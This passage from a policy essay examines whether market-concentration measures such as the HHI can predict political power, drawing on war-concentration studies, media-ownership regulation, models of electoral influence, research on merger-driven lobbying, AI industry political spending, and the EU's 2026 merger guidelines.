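The first term depends only on how many powers there are, and the second also depends on how unequal they are. Four equal powers have an HHI of 2,500, and so do five powers if one has 40 percent and the others have 15 percent each. CON is 0 for the four equal powers and 0.25 for the five unequal ones.

Singer and his colleagues compared CON with the amount of war in the years that followed. More concentrated capabilities went with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth. Uncertainty about who would win may have made leaders cautious in the nineteenth century and led them to miscalculate in the twentieth, but the data can't establish that explanation.

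Higher scores meant more danger in the nineteenth century but less in the twentieth, so no single threshold could have identified the dangerous periods in both.

Later researchers did not settle the matter. In *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, Mansfield (1992) found no consensus in the earlier work. His own results suggested an inverted U, with wars most frequent at middling levels of concentration and less frequent at both extremes. If he is right, a rule that treats every score above a single threshold as dangerous would wrongly flag the most concentrated systems, where wars are less frequent. An analyst would need two thresholds, one on each side of the peak. In 2010, Ray and Bentley asked in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* whether there was any connection. Research on CON had by then continued for almost four decades, and one recent book had called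 it the most potent predictor of conflict between states.

The other common way to describe the distribution of power is polarity, which counts the powers that stand far above the rest. A world with two such powers is bipolar, and a world with more is multipolar. In *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power* (1993), Mansfield argues that this count rests on two doubtful assumptions: that inequalities among the major powers don't matter, and that analysts can ignore major powers that aren't poles. If four powers' shares of capabilities change from 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent to 55, 25, 10 and 10 percent, an analyst might still call the world bipolar, but the HHI rises from 3,400 to 3,850. Mansfield thinks concentration should supplement polarity for this reason. His argument supports using the formula, even if it measures inequality only roughly.

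But neither the HHI nor CON accounts for alliances. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman measured how far the great powers had grouped themselves into alliance blocs from 1815 to 1965 and compared this with CON. The correlation was 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Capabilities were close to their most even distribution around 1900, but the alliance blocs were unusually tight just before the First World War. A score based on separate countries would have missed those blocs, just as an HHI based on separate AI companies misses a government that directs several of them.

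Wayman also found that concentration had little to do with how often wars broke out but more to do with their size. He called a period bipolar if the two strongest powers had more than half of all great-power capabilities. The other periods made up 34 percent of the time but produced only 27 percent of the wars, a difference that could easily be chance. But three quarters of the wars in those periods were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of the wars in bipolar periods were small. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were few such wars and the relationship weakened when Wayman moved the cutoffs.

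All of these studies have to decide which countries to include. Taagepera and Ray ask whether Austria from 1939 to 1944 was a state with zero power or no state at all. The choice hardly affects the HHI, because the square of a tiny share is close to zero, but it can change CON a great deal. If three powers have 45, 35 and 20 percent, CON is 0.22. Adding two powers with almost nothing raises it to 0.45, although nothing has changed for the first three. An analyst who replaced the HHI with CON for AI companies would have to decide whether to count every start-up.

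Taagepera and Ray also imagine two isolated continents, each completely dominated by one country. When the continents make contact, they become a single system and measured concentration drops sharply, from an HHI of 10,000 on each continent to 5,000 overall if the two dominant countries are equally strong. Contact might eventually help the weaker countries by giving them another possible ally, but the score falls immediately, before any country has gained freedom.

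### The FCC's Diversity Index

Media regulators have reason to measure power over opinion because they decide whether one company may own both a city's newspaper and its television station. In June 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, loosened its limits on such cross-ownership and justified the new limits with a Diversity Index modeled on the HHI.

The FCC calculated the index for a local market in three steps:

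1. Give each medium a weight based on a survey that asked people where they got local news. Television received 33.8 percent, radio 24.9 percent, daily newspapers 20.2 percent, the internet 12.5 percent and weekly newspapers 8.6 percent.
2. Divide each medium's weight equally among its outlets. In a city with ten television stations, each station gets 3.38 percent.
3. Add up the shares of all the outlets that each owner controls, square the totals and sum the squares.

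If the city also has two daily newspapers, each gets 10.1 percent. When a station buys one of the newspapers, the index rises by 2 × 3.38 × 10.1, or about 68 points. But if the station attracts 30 percent of the city's television news audience and the newspaper has 80 percent of daily circulation, shares based on audience would be 10.1 percent for the station and 16.2 percent for the newspaper. The same purchase would then raise the index by about 328 points, most of which the equal division misses.

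The FCC defended equal shares by saying it cared about which outlets were available, not which were popular. It argued that any station could broadcast a viewpoint and audiences could switch to it. The argument has some merit, since a small outlet can break an important story. But the FCC had used people's habits to weight each medium, so it was inconsistent to ignore those habits when weighting outlets within a medium.

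In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's new limits by a 2–1 vote. It pointed out that in New York City, the FCC's index gave a community college's television station a share of about 1.5 percent, slightly more than the company that owned the *New York Times* and a radio station. The judges wrote that accepting this would require them to "abandon both logic and reality". They also thought the FCC had given the internet too much weight, because many of the websites people used for local news belonged to newspapers and television stations that the index had already counted. Finally, the FCC had applied its own scores inconsistently, allowing some combinations of outlets that raised the index more than others it prohibited.

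The court objected mainly to the shares that went into the formula and the limits that the FCC drew from the results, not in principle to the HHI as a starting point. Better shares would have answered the complaint about the college station, but not fixed the problem that arises in parliaments, where the score falls when a leader's opponents fragment. The FCC dropped the Diversity Index in its next review of the ownership rules.

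### Axel Springer and ProSiebenSat.1

German media law starts from one company's share instead of the whole market's concentration. Under the rules in force in the 2000s, the law presumed that a company had dominant power over opinion if its television channels attracted 30 percent of the national audience. The threshold was 25 percent if the company also had a dominant position in a related media market, or if its influence across all its media matched that of a broadcaster with a 30 percent audience share.

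In 2005 Axel Springer, the publisher of Germany's best-selling newspaper, *Bild*, agreed to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1. The group had about 22 percent of the television audience and Springer had almost none, so the deal would not have crossed either of the two thresholds. But the national commission on media concentration (KEK) thought a company with both *Bild* and a major television group would have far more influence than a 22 percent audience share alone would give it.

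The KEK therefore converted Springer's other media into equivalent shares of the television audience. It judged that daily newspapers influence opinion about two thirds as strongly as television, based on the persuasive force of pictures and sound and on each medium's reach and timeliness. Springer's share of the daily press, about 26 percent, therefore counted as 17 percent of the television audience. After adding smaller amounts for magazines and other media, the KEK concluded that the merged company would have influence equivalent to a television audience share of more than 42 percent. It rejected the deal in January 2006.

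The result did not depend on the exact weight of two thirds. That figure looks arbitrary, and nobody can observe how many newspaper readers equal one television viewer. But even with newspapers as the only medium added to television, any weight above about 0.31 would have brought the total to 30 percent. The law also gave broadcasters credits for carrying regional programs and programs from independent producers, which could have reduced the 22 percent to 17. A weight of one half would still have brought the total to 30 percent.

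The courts eventually sided with Springer, which had abandoned the purchase in 2006. A Bavarian court ruled in 2012 that the KEK should have cleared the deal, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld that result in 2014. ProSiebenSat.1's audience share was below the 25 percent at which the statute called for counting other media, and the courts did not let the KEK count newspapers to make up the difference.

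The KEK's approach probably measured influence more accurately, since a politician in 2006 had good reason to fear *Bild*. But a company planning a purchase could not have known in advance how the KEK would convert a newspaper into television share, though it could look up its actual television share. A regulator that tried to combine an AI company's chatbot, cloud business and military contracts into one score would face the same objection.

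Germany's cartel office also prohibited the deal under ordinary competition law later in January 2006, because of its effects on advertising and newspaper markets, and the courts upheld the decision. The case supports the view that antitrust can protect politics as a side effect, but the protection depended on Springer and ProSiebenSat.1 both selling advertising. If a buyer with political ambitions but no media business had wanted ProSiebenSat.1, the cartel office would have had much less to object to.

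### How far could an owner swing an election?

In *Media Power* (2018), the economist Andrea Prat asked how much better one candidate could be than another and still lose because a single media owner favored the other side. Prat asked this instead of how concentrated the media are.

In a simple version of the model, candidate B is better than candidate A. A fraction q of honest news reports favor B, where q is more than one half. One owner, who controls a share g of the news each voter follows, publishes only reports that favor A. The other outlets report honestly. Voters don't realize that anyone is biased, so they support whichever candidate most of the reports favor.

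1. Reports favorable to B reach voters only through the other outlets, so they make up (1 − g) × q of what voters see.

2. A wins if this is less than one half, which means

 q < 1 / (2 × (1 − g))

3. Rescale q so that 0 means the candidates are equally good and 1 means all honest reports favor B. The owner's power is then the largest advantage that B can have and still lose:

 power = g / (1 − g)

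An owner with 20 percent of voters' attention has a power of 0.25, so candidate A can win even when almost 62.5 percent of honest reports favor candidate B. Power rises to 0.67 at 40 percent of attention and to 1 at 50 percent, where the owner can elect anyone. The important boundary is at one half, as in a parliament. It follows from how the model describes voters' decisions, which a sum of squared shares does not take into account.

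Prat measured attention voter by voter, because two owners with the same market share can have very different amounts of power. Suppose an owner supplies 30 percent of all the news people consume. If every voter gets 30 percent of their news from the owner, candidate A can win even when 71 percent of honest reports favor candidate B. But if 30 percent of voters get all their news from the owner and the rest get none, B wins by 70 to 30, however biased the owner is. The owner contributes 900 points to the HHI in both cases.

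Real voters have party loyalties, so captive voters can matter more than this example suggests. If 70 percent of voters are evenly divided, an owner who controls the other 30 percent decides the election. Prat's full model allows for differences in voters' political preferences.

Prat used surveys of Americans' news habits from 2000 to 2012 to rank the country's media companies. Broadcasters ranked above newspapers and online media in every version of the ranking. News Corp, which then owned Fox News, ranked first, followed by groups such as Comcast, the owner of NBC, and Time Warner, the owner of CNN. Prat could not rule out that each of the three largest companies was powerful enough to swing most presidential elections.

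That result is an upper bound because it assumes that voters are as gullible as possible, while many viewers know that a channel leans one way and adjust for it. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News before the 2000 election with towns where they had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. This is far below Prat's upper bound, but it could matter in an election as close as that one, in which George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes.

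Prat also found that a simple function of attention shares gives nearly the same ranking as the full model. This suggests that a regulator might not need data on every voter. The regulator would still have to measure attention to news instead of revenue, and look at each owner instead of the whole market.

The same method could work for AI assistants. A government could ask people what share of their political information comes from each assistant and what other sources they use, and then estimate how far one company could mislead them. ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of assistant users in May 2026, but that figure doesn't measure its power to mislead, because most of those people also follow other news and many never ask about politics. Prat's index covers only persuasion, so it wouldn't measure control that a company gained by hacking or through military contracts.

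### The AI Power Disparity Index

The more successful of these measures each concern one actor and one kind of power. Taagepera's supplement concerns the largest party's ability to pass laws, and Prat's index concerns one owner's ability to change an election. The HHI describes a whole market, so it can't show whether a given actor can do a given thing. Correcting this required information that the shares did not contain, such as a voting rule, a set of alliances or a theory of how voters respond to news.

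*The AI Power Disparity Index*, which Rachel Kim and four colleagues proposed in 2025, would go further and measure the power that each actor has over each other actor. Kim and her colleagues start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For each pair, the index would cover

- the resources A could use, such as money, data or compute
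- the means by which A could use them, such as laws, lawsuits or offers of funding
- the parts of B's behavior that A could affect
- how much A could change the probability that B acts in a certain way
- what it would cost A to exert this influence, and what it would cost B to comply.

Suppose a company wants a legislature to reject a safety bill. The bill has a 70 percent chance of passing if the company does nothing and 40 percent if it threatens to move its data centers abroad, so the company's influence on this vote is 30 percentage points. That estimate doesn't measure the company's influence on any other vote. The legislature's power over the company needs a separate estimate, because power in one direction doesn't cancel power in the other. Four actors have 12 of these one-way relationships, and 20 actors have 380.

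Kim and her colleagues begin with four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, which includes the general public. They think the technology sector has recently gained power over the other three because it has more money and better models. They accept that these groups are crude and that later versions could divide them. Dividing the technology sector would be essential for detecting a capability lead, because one company pulling two years ahead of its competitors would completely alter the balance within the sector but might hardly change the sector's total power.

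The index does not yet have a formula. Kim and her colleagues follow a ten-step handbook for building an index, published by the OECD and the European Commission, and their paper concentrates on the first step, defining what the index should measure. They recommend that experts from all four groups choose the indicators, the data sources and the final list of actors. The experts would answer several rounds of questions, see an anonymous summary after each round and revise their answers until the answers stopped changing much. Anonymity matters because a researcher who depends on a company for funding might not want to contradict its representative in public.

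This process can show what experts agree on, but their agreement would not make the weights correct. The FCC's experts had survey data on where people got their news and still gave a college station more weight than the *New York Times*. Kim and her colleagues warn that the dimensions of power may not be comparable, so they plan to publish separate scores and a written report as well as an overall profile for each actor. This would avoid some of the false precision of a single number but give up much of the simplicity they admire in the HHI.

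Their definition creates another difficulty because they limit the index to power that an actor exercises, as distinct from a capacity it may never use. Political control includes unused ability, and a company with a decisive lead might be most dangerous before it had done anything. The list of resources would capture some of this ability, since advanced models and compute count whether or not anyone uses them against a government. But if a company kept its best model secret, the index could miss it as easily as a market share calculation could.

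Researchers could check the older measures against known events, such as which parties passed laws, when wars began and how towns voted after Fox News arrived, and some measures failed. Nobody has yet used AI to take control of a state, so a new index of AI power could not be checked against such a case. Its builders could test it on smaller events, such as whether a government changed a law after a company threatened to leave, but an index that predicted these well might still fail to predict a seizure of power by one company or ministry whose AI system no rival could match.

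## Whether market concentration predicts political influence well enough

A new index of AI power would take years to build, while officials already know how to use the HHI. If concentrated markets usually produce politically powerful firms, the 1,800 threshold could be worth watching as a rough political warning, even though nobody designed it for that. Like a fever, a high HHI would be a good reason to look for a problem, though it would not identify the problem.

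### The political history of merger law

Congress strengthened the merger statute in 1950 partly because it feared for democracy. Section 7 of the Clayton Act already covered purchases of a company's shares, and the Celler-Kefauver Act extended it to purchases of assets. One sponsor, Representative Emanuel Celler, read aloud from a report that blamed German monopolies in steel, rubber and coal for bringing Hitler to power. The other, Senator Estes Kefauver, warned that people who lose control of their economic welfare "also lose the means to direct their political future".

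The text of the act mentions none of this, so judges had to decide how much weight to give the speeches. In *Brown Shoe* (1962) the Supreme Court relied on them heavily. Brown made about 4 percent of the country's shoes and wanted to keep Kinney, a chain of shoe stores that also made about 0.5 percent. The merger raised the HHI for shoe manufacturing by 4 points. The Court ruled against it because of its effects on shoe stores, where the two companies together sold more than 20 percent of women's shoes in each of 32 cities. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress had accepted "occasional higher costs and prices" for the sake of decentralized industry.

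In 1966 the Court also ruled against a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains with 4.7 and 4.2 percent of sales. The market's HHI was about 300, which is about what 33 equal-sized firms would produce. These cases support the view that merger law once had a political purpose, but they don't support 1,800 as the political threshold, because judges who took the political fears seriously intervened at far lower levels.

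By the late 1970s, courts and economists were narrowing antitrust to economic effects. Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, objected in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that excluding political values was "bad history, bad policy, and bad law". He feared that concentrated economic power would create antidemocratic pressure, and that a few private decision makers would control the welfare of everyone else. He also thought that an economy dominated by giant firms would force the state to intervene more heavily. But he did not want antitrust to protect small firms from more efficient rivals.

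That same year, Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to ban mergers between companies that each had more than $2 billion in assets or sales, whatever their market shares. Congress did not pass it. The bill's supporters were worried about company size, which the HHI does not measure.

Hovenkamp's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines: Law, Fact, and Method* (2024) gives the usual answer to Pitofsky, though it does not reply to him directly. Hovenkamp points to hundreds of federal decisions since the 1890s that describe the purpose of antitrust as preventing higher prices or lower output. Judges as different as Sonia Sotomayor and Brett Kavanaugh have said that merger law is directed at market power. He calls the share limits in the 1960s cases "stabs in the dark" and notes that no set of merger guidelines has ever adopted them. The Court had better support for the 30 percent share it used in *Philadelphia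 National Bank*, a year after *Brown Shoe*. It cited four economists. According to Hovenkamp, three of them wanted to stop mergers that created a firm with 20 percent of the market, and the fourth put the limit at 25 percent.

Pitofsky was right about what Congress feared in 1950, and Hovenkamp is right about the law judges apply now. But neither settles whether concentration leads to political power, because a legislature can fear something that rarely happens.

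### Why a concentrated industry might lobby more

Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, calls the loop between market power and political power a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. A firm in a competitive market has little reason to lobby because, as ProMarket, a blog that Zingales helps edit, explains, it would pay the full cost for only a share of the benefit and has no excess profits to spend.

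According to a CFA Institute summary (2018), Zingales thinks the strength of the circle depends on six factors outside the market, including the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and courts, and campaign finance law. Two countries with identical markets could therefore have very different levels of corporate influence, so a single HHI threshold could not be right for both.

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, add a second reason for competitive industries to lobby less. Even if all the firms in an industry agree to lobby together, they may compete away what they win. Their model is Cournot's with one addition, a regulation R that increases demand for the firms' product, such as a tariff on an imported substitute. The price is

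P = A + R − Q

where A reflects the size of the market and Q is total output. Each firm's marginal cost is 1. Cowgill and colleagues start with two firms that merge into a monopoly, but the standard Cournot solution extends to any number n of equal firms. Each firm earns

profit = [(A + R − 1)/(n + 1)]²

If A is 11 and the firms persuade a regulator to raise R from 0 to 1, the gains are as follows.

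| Equal firms | HHI | Gain to each firm | Gain to all firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 1.74 |
| 6 | 1,667 | 0.43 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.58 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

A monopolist gains three times as much from the regulation as ten competitors gain in total, so it would be willing to spend much more to get it. This supports treating the HHI as a political warning, because in the model the incentive to lobby always rises with the index. However, the incentive does not jump at 1,800. Going from six firms to five takes the market across that threshold and raises the joint gain by 13 percent.

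The circle may also have a limit. In *Market Competition and Political Influence*, Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022) model a policymaker and competing firms that influence each other over time. Market power and political power reinforce each other at first, but with too much market power, the interests of the policymaker and the dominant firm diverge. Intuitively, a firm with no serious competitors has less reason to pay politicians for protection. This divergence does not necessarily help the public, since the paper shows that it can make the market even less efficient. But if the model is right, the markets with the highest HHI scores need not contain the firms with the closest political allies.

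### What happens to lobbying after a merger

Cowgill and colleagues tested the idea on US companies that file public financial statements, from 1999 to 2017. They grouped more than 15,000 companies into about 12,000 "composite firms", each made up of companies that eventually merged or a single company that never did. Suppose one company spends $100,000 on lobbying, another spends $50,000, and after merging they spend $200,000. The composite firm's spending has risen by $50,000. Adding the two together from the start avoids counting the acquired company's existing lobbying as new.

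The first of two estimation methods compared the change in each composite firm's lobbying after its mergers with changes at other firms, controlling for revenue. Each merger was associated with an additional $69,000 to $74,000 in lobbying spending per half-year.

That comparison could mislead if some other event caused both the merger and the lobbying. They therefore also predicted each firm's mergers from merger waves, periods when many companies in an industry merge. A firm that earned most of its revenue in an industry with a wave was more likely to merge, for reasons partly outside its control. This second method gave larger estimates, $142,000 to $179,000 per half-year. Together, the two methods suggest a rise of roughly 15 to 35 percent in merging firms' lobbying spending.

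Mergers also prompted some companies to start lobbying. A merger raised the chance that a firm set up its first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 percentage points under the first method and by about 7 under the second. That matters because companies seldom stop lobbying once they have a team; they lobbied in 87 percent of the remaining half-years. Trade associations also spent more after mergers in their industries. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

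Cowgill and colleagues tested two other explanations. Firms might have lobbied to get the merger approved, but spending hardly rose in the six months before it. Politicians might also have become more hostile to the firms afterwards, but a measure of political risk based on what executives discussed in earnings calls showed no increase. A remaining weakness is that changes in regulation are one cause of merger waves, as they acknowledge. If Congress rewrites the rules for an industry, companies may both merge and hire lobbyists in response.

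The study is the best evidence for using concentration as a warning sign of political influence, but it doesn't test the market's HHI. Its main measure is the number of separate companies left in each composite firm. An alternative version uses an HHI of how revenue is divided among the companies that will merge, not among all the sellers in a market. In a 2025 summary, Cowgill and colleagues write that the effects were strongest among large firms and in industries that were already concentrated. The finding about concentrated industries gives some support for watching the level of the HHI, but not for any particular threshold.

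The amounts are also small. The composite firms that merged had average revenue of about $3 billion per half-year, so even an extra $180,000 of lobbying is about 0.006 percent of revenue. Lobbying can cost little compared with what firms gain from it, so a small budget doesn't prove that a firm has little influence. But an increase of this size is far from enough to overcome a government's resistance.

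By contrast, McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) compared industries and found no positive correlation between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying spending is. They wrote in a summary of their work that concentrated industries also did not devote a larger share of revenue to lobbying. They warn against reshaping antitrust on the assumption that economic power turns into political power, but accept that their findings do not remove every concern.

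One reply, in The Sling, is that much corporate influence never appears in lobbying disclosures. A company can pay for research, fund advocacy groups or offer officials jobs. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to Cowgill and colleagues' lobbying data. Campaigners on each side draw stronger conclusions than either study supports. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Democracy for Sale* (2021) argues that concentration increases lobbying, while ITIF's *Oops It Turns Out Aggressive Antitrust Would Increase Business Lobbying* (2023) argues that breaking up concentration would.

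The two studies can both be right. Industries differ in how much regulation they face, how much they sell to the government and how long they have had lobbyists, and these differences could hide the effect of concentration in comparisons between industries. Following the same firms through a merger removes many of these differences. But the comparison between industries is the relevant one for anyone who wants to use 1,800 as a warning, because they would be comparing the HHIs of different markets to decide which to worry about.

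### Market share or company size?

The argument about who pays for lobbying seems to be about market share, but a little algebra shows that it is about size. Suppose a favorable rule is worth a fraction b of each firm's revenue, and getting the rule costs F. A firm with share s of an industry whose total revenue is Y will pay for it alone if

b × s × Y > F

A firm's market share multiplied by total market revenue is the firm's own revenue, so its share doesn't separately affect whether it will pay for a rule. If the rule is worth 1 percent of the firm's revenue and costs $5 million to get, any firm with revenue above $500 million will pay.

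The HHI doesn't measure the size of a market, because multiplying every firm's sales by a thousand leaves all the shares unchanged. But market size affects whether a company has enough to gain from lobbying. Suppose successful lobbying would gain a company 1 percent of its revenue. A company with 90 percent of a $100 million market has revenue of $90 million, so it would gain $900,000. That is too little for it to lobby, although the market's HHI is above 8,100. A company with 5 percent of a $200 billion market has revenue of $10 billion and would lobby to gain $100 million, yet if that market has twenty equal firms, its HHI is only 500.

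Within a single industry, market share and firm size rise together, so people easily confuse them. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that both matter. Their estimates control for revenue throughout, so growth alone doesn't explain why merging firms lobbied more. The effect was also stronger when the merging firms came from the same industry, as the theory about competing away the gains predicts. In one set of estimates, a merger added about $83,000 in lobbying per half-year if all the companies in the composite firm had the same industry code, but about $51,000 if they spanned five.

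The effect also depended heavily on firm size. Among firms with revenue above the median, a merger added about $66,000 to lobbying spending per half-year. Among smaller firms, it added about $16,000, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the gap arises because small firms spend little on lobbying to begin with. Cowgill and colleagues also cite Matilde Bombardini's earlier finding that industries with more firms above a certain size lobby more.

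Industries with many small firms can still be influential if they organize. The National Association of Realtors represents more than a million real estate agents, most of whom work alone or in small offices, and it is regularly among the biggest spenders on federal lobbying. Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that firms in concentrated industries tend to lobby individually, while firms in competitive ones rely more on trade associations. So the HHI may predict who does the lobbying better than how much an industry lobbies.

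Even an imperfect proxy can carry some information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of 1,000 markets contain an actor with dangerous political power, and that the HHI threshold flags four of those five and 30 percent of the rest. About 1.3 percent of the 303 flagged markets would then be dangerous, compared with 0.14 percent of the unflagged ones, so a flagged market would be about nine times as likely to be dangerous. That would justify a closer look at the flagged markets but not action against them. It would also leave one dangerous market unexamined, which could matter more than all the false alarms if the actor in it had a decisive lead. Research on lobbying can't supply real numbers because it doesn't measure political control.

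### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their backers began preparing for the 2026 US elections more than a year ahead. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025. It supports candidates who prefer one light national rule for AI over separate state laws. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections.

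In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The group is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so the public knows about this gift because Anthropic announced it. The Sling's complaint about disclosure has some merit here.

The two sides backed opposing campaigns in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A committee affiliated with Leading the Future spent more than $1 million on advertising against him, some of it about his former job at the data company Palantir and that company's work for immigration authorities. A committee affiliated with Public First Action spent $450,000 supporting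 him. So one leading AI company had funded one side, while the president of another and one of that company's investors had funded the other.

Supporters of the proxy can cite this case, because if OpenAI and Anthropic had been one company, the same leaders would have controlled both sums, and Bores might have had no large backer in the industry. But the contest in New York depended on the donors' disagreement about regulation, and two companies are enough for that. A market with only two equal firms has an HHI of 5,000.

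Having more competitors in a market offers little protection against political influence when those competitors want the same policies. In 2024 several competing cryptocurrency companies jointly funded a super PAC called Fairshake, which spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of their industry. Brown lost. He might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump won the state easily, but other politicians could see that they might face similar spending if they opposed the industry.

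An HHI based on political money instead of sales, counting only the three sums above ($125 million, $65 million and $20 million), is about 4,590. But Meta and Leading the Future both wanted fewer state rules on AI, and treating them as one side raises the score to about 8,280. As with companies that answer to the same state, an analyst has to know who is on the same side before the score means much.

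Market share is also a poor guide to which technology company spends most on lobbying. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI less than $2 million, although far more people used ChatGPT than Meta's assistant as their main AI chatbot. Meta is an older and much larger company, and it also lobbies about social media and privacy, so the comparison is not about AI alone. Still, it fits the view that influence rises with a company's total resources.

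AI companies' political spending has not given them control of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several of the largest technology companies wanted the moratorium. These companies got part of what they wanted in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On this question, a sympathetic president helped them more than lobbying the Senate had, and neither the vote nor the order was related to a change in market shares.

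### The case for a political test

If concentration is only a rough proxy for political influence, merger review could examine that influence directly. Cowgill and colleagues think officials who look only at prices underestimate the harm to consumers, because this leaves out the regulations a merged firm may obtain. In VoxEU's *Political power and market power*, they suggest that merger guidelines could take lobbying power into account. Such a test could also consider who the buyer is, which the HHI does not measure.

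Existing law does not go this far, even as its strongest supporters would apply it. Open Markets Institute's *Expert Brief* warns that the concentration of AI will "weaken our democracies" and calls for agencies to block mergers and partnerships. But the legal powers it recommends mostly require a threat to competition.

A political test would be hard to apply with current evidence. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power in the United States* described an early version of the merger study as welcome but not robust enough for enforcers to use in measuring the effect. The later version has better methods but still estimates an average across thousands of firms, so an official could not use it to predict what one merger would do. A court also would not block a $10 billion merger because the companies might spend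 another $300,000 a year on lobbyists.

Cowgill and colleagues also suggest regulating lobbying and campaign finance. This is important for AI because a limit on donations, unlike a merger test, would apply to a company that grew by inventing a better model and to donations from its president's personal fortune.

### Omnicom and Skydance

Two US mergers in 2025 show how officials can use approval powers when politics enters the review. In June the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its competitor Interpublic for about $13.5 billion, on the condition that Omnicom not steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views unless a particular client asked it to.

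The FTC justified this on competition grounds, arguing that a merger between two of the six large advertising groups would make it easier for the remaining five to coordinate boycotts. Antitrust law can apply when competing agencies agree to deny a publisher revenue, whatever the publisher's politics. Supporters saw the condition as protecting conservative media from private censorship, which is a version of Pitofsky's fear that a few private decision makers would have too much power.

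But the condition restricts what Omnicom may do by itself as well as what it may agree to with rivals. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency had written the order to stop Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings, as punishment for NewsGuard's opinions. An official who disliked a different set of publishers could use the same kind of condition in the opposite direction.

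The second case involved the FCC, which already applies a broad public-interest test to transfers of broadcast licenses. In July 2025 it approved the $8 billion merger of Paramount, the owner of CBS, with the film company Skydance. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS, to offer a range of political viewpoints and to have no diversity, equity and inclusion programs. A few weeks before the approval, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which Trump accused CBS of deceptively editing an interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount said the settlement was unrelated to the merger.

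FCC chairman Brendan Carr presented the promises as a way to restore trust in the news. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who voted against approval, called them "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions". Skydance owned no television stations, so the merger did not change the HHI of any broadcasting market. A review limited to concentration among broadcasters would have given the FCC no reason to ask about CBS's news coverage.

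Clear thresholds are useful because they limit what officials can demand. Suppose a merger is worth $500 million to two companies. If the companies think there is a 20 percent chance that officials will block it unless they make a political concession, they would accept one costing up to $100 million. If the rules are clear and the companies easily satisfy them, the chance might be 1 percent, and they would give up no more than $5 million. A vague political test raises that chance, and with it the concession companies would accept. In an AI merger, the concession could be a promise about how a chatbot answers questions on immigration or the last election. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has shown that a government may try to change an AI company's policies by means other than merger review.

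Refusing to adopt an explicit political test does not keep politics out of merger review, since the Omnicom condition came out of ordinary merger law. But the FTC at least had to describe a harm to competition, which gave critics something specific to challenge. Officials who could cite "democracy" as a reason would have much more discretion. A legislature that still wanted a political test could reduce the danger by banning conditions on the content of news or AI answers, requiring published evidence and letting courts review the decision.

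### The European Commission's 2026 guidelines

The European Union has kept the two kinds of review mostly separate. The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on December 7, 2026, which will apply to mergers notified after January 1, 2027 (EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026)). They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008. Germany and France had pushed for changes that would help European companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026), while regulators insisted that shoppers would still be protected from higher prices.

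The European Commission now treats sustainability and resilience as competitive factors in some cases, and gives its first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a product that a rival is developing in order to shut it down (The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026)). In the April 2026 draft, the benefits it could consider also included privacy, security of supply, and choice, including media and cultural diversity (Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026)). These benefits go beyond price, but the Commission treats them as benefits that competition brings to customers. The legal test is still whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, and the Commission described the primary mission of merger control as unchanged on its page about the draft.

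Part of the draft addresses a weakness of the HHI that matters for AI. The Commission proposed to judge a company's "dynamic competitive potential" from evidence such as research spending, patents and access to data, because market shares may not reveal power in markets driven by innovation. Houthoff notes that a firm with no market share can still count as an important competitive force. An AI developer with an excellent unreleased model would fit that description. The draft also included a safe harbor for purchases of small innovative companies. Where the buyer's and target's work overlaps, the safe harbor would apply only if their combined share is below 40 percent and at least three independent firms have comparable research projects.

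National governments are mainly responsible for protecting political interests. Under Article 21(4) of the EU Merger Regulation, a member state may act against a merger that the Commission considers harmless to competition. The adopted guidelines explain when this is allowed. Under the draft guidelines, a government could act without the Commission's prior approval to protect public security, media plurality or the soundness of banks and insurers, but needed approval to protect any other public interest. Loyens & Loeff's *A new playbook for EU merger control* links media plurality to the European Media Freedom Act, a separate EU law that national authorities help enforce.

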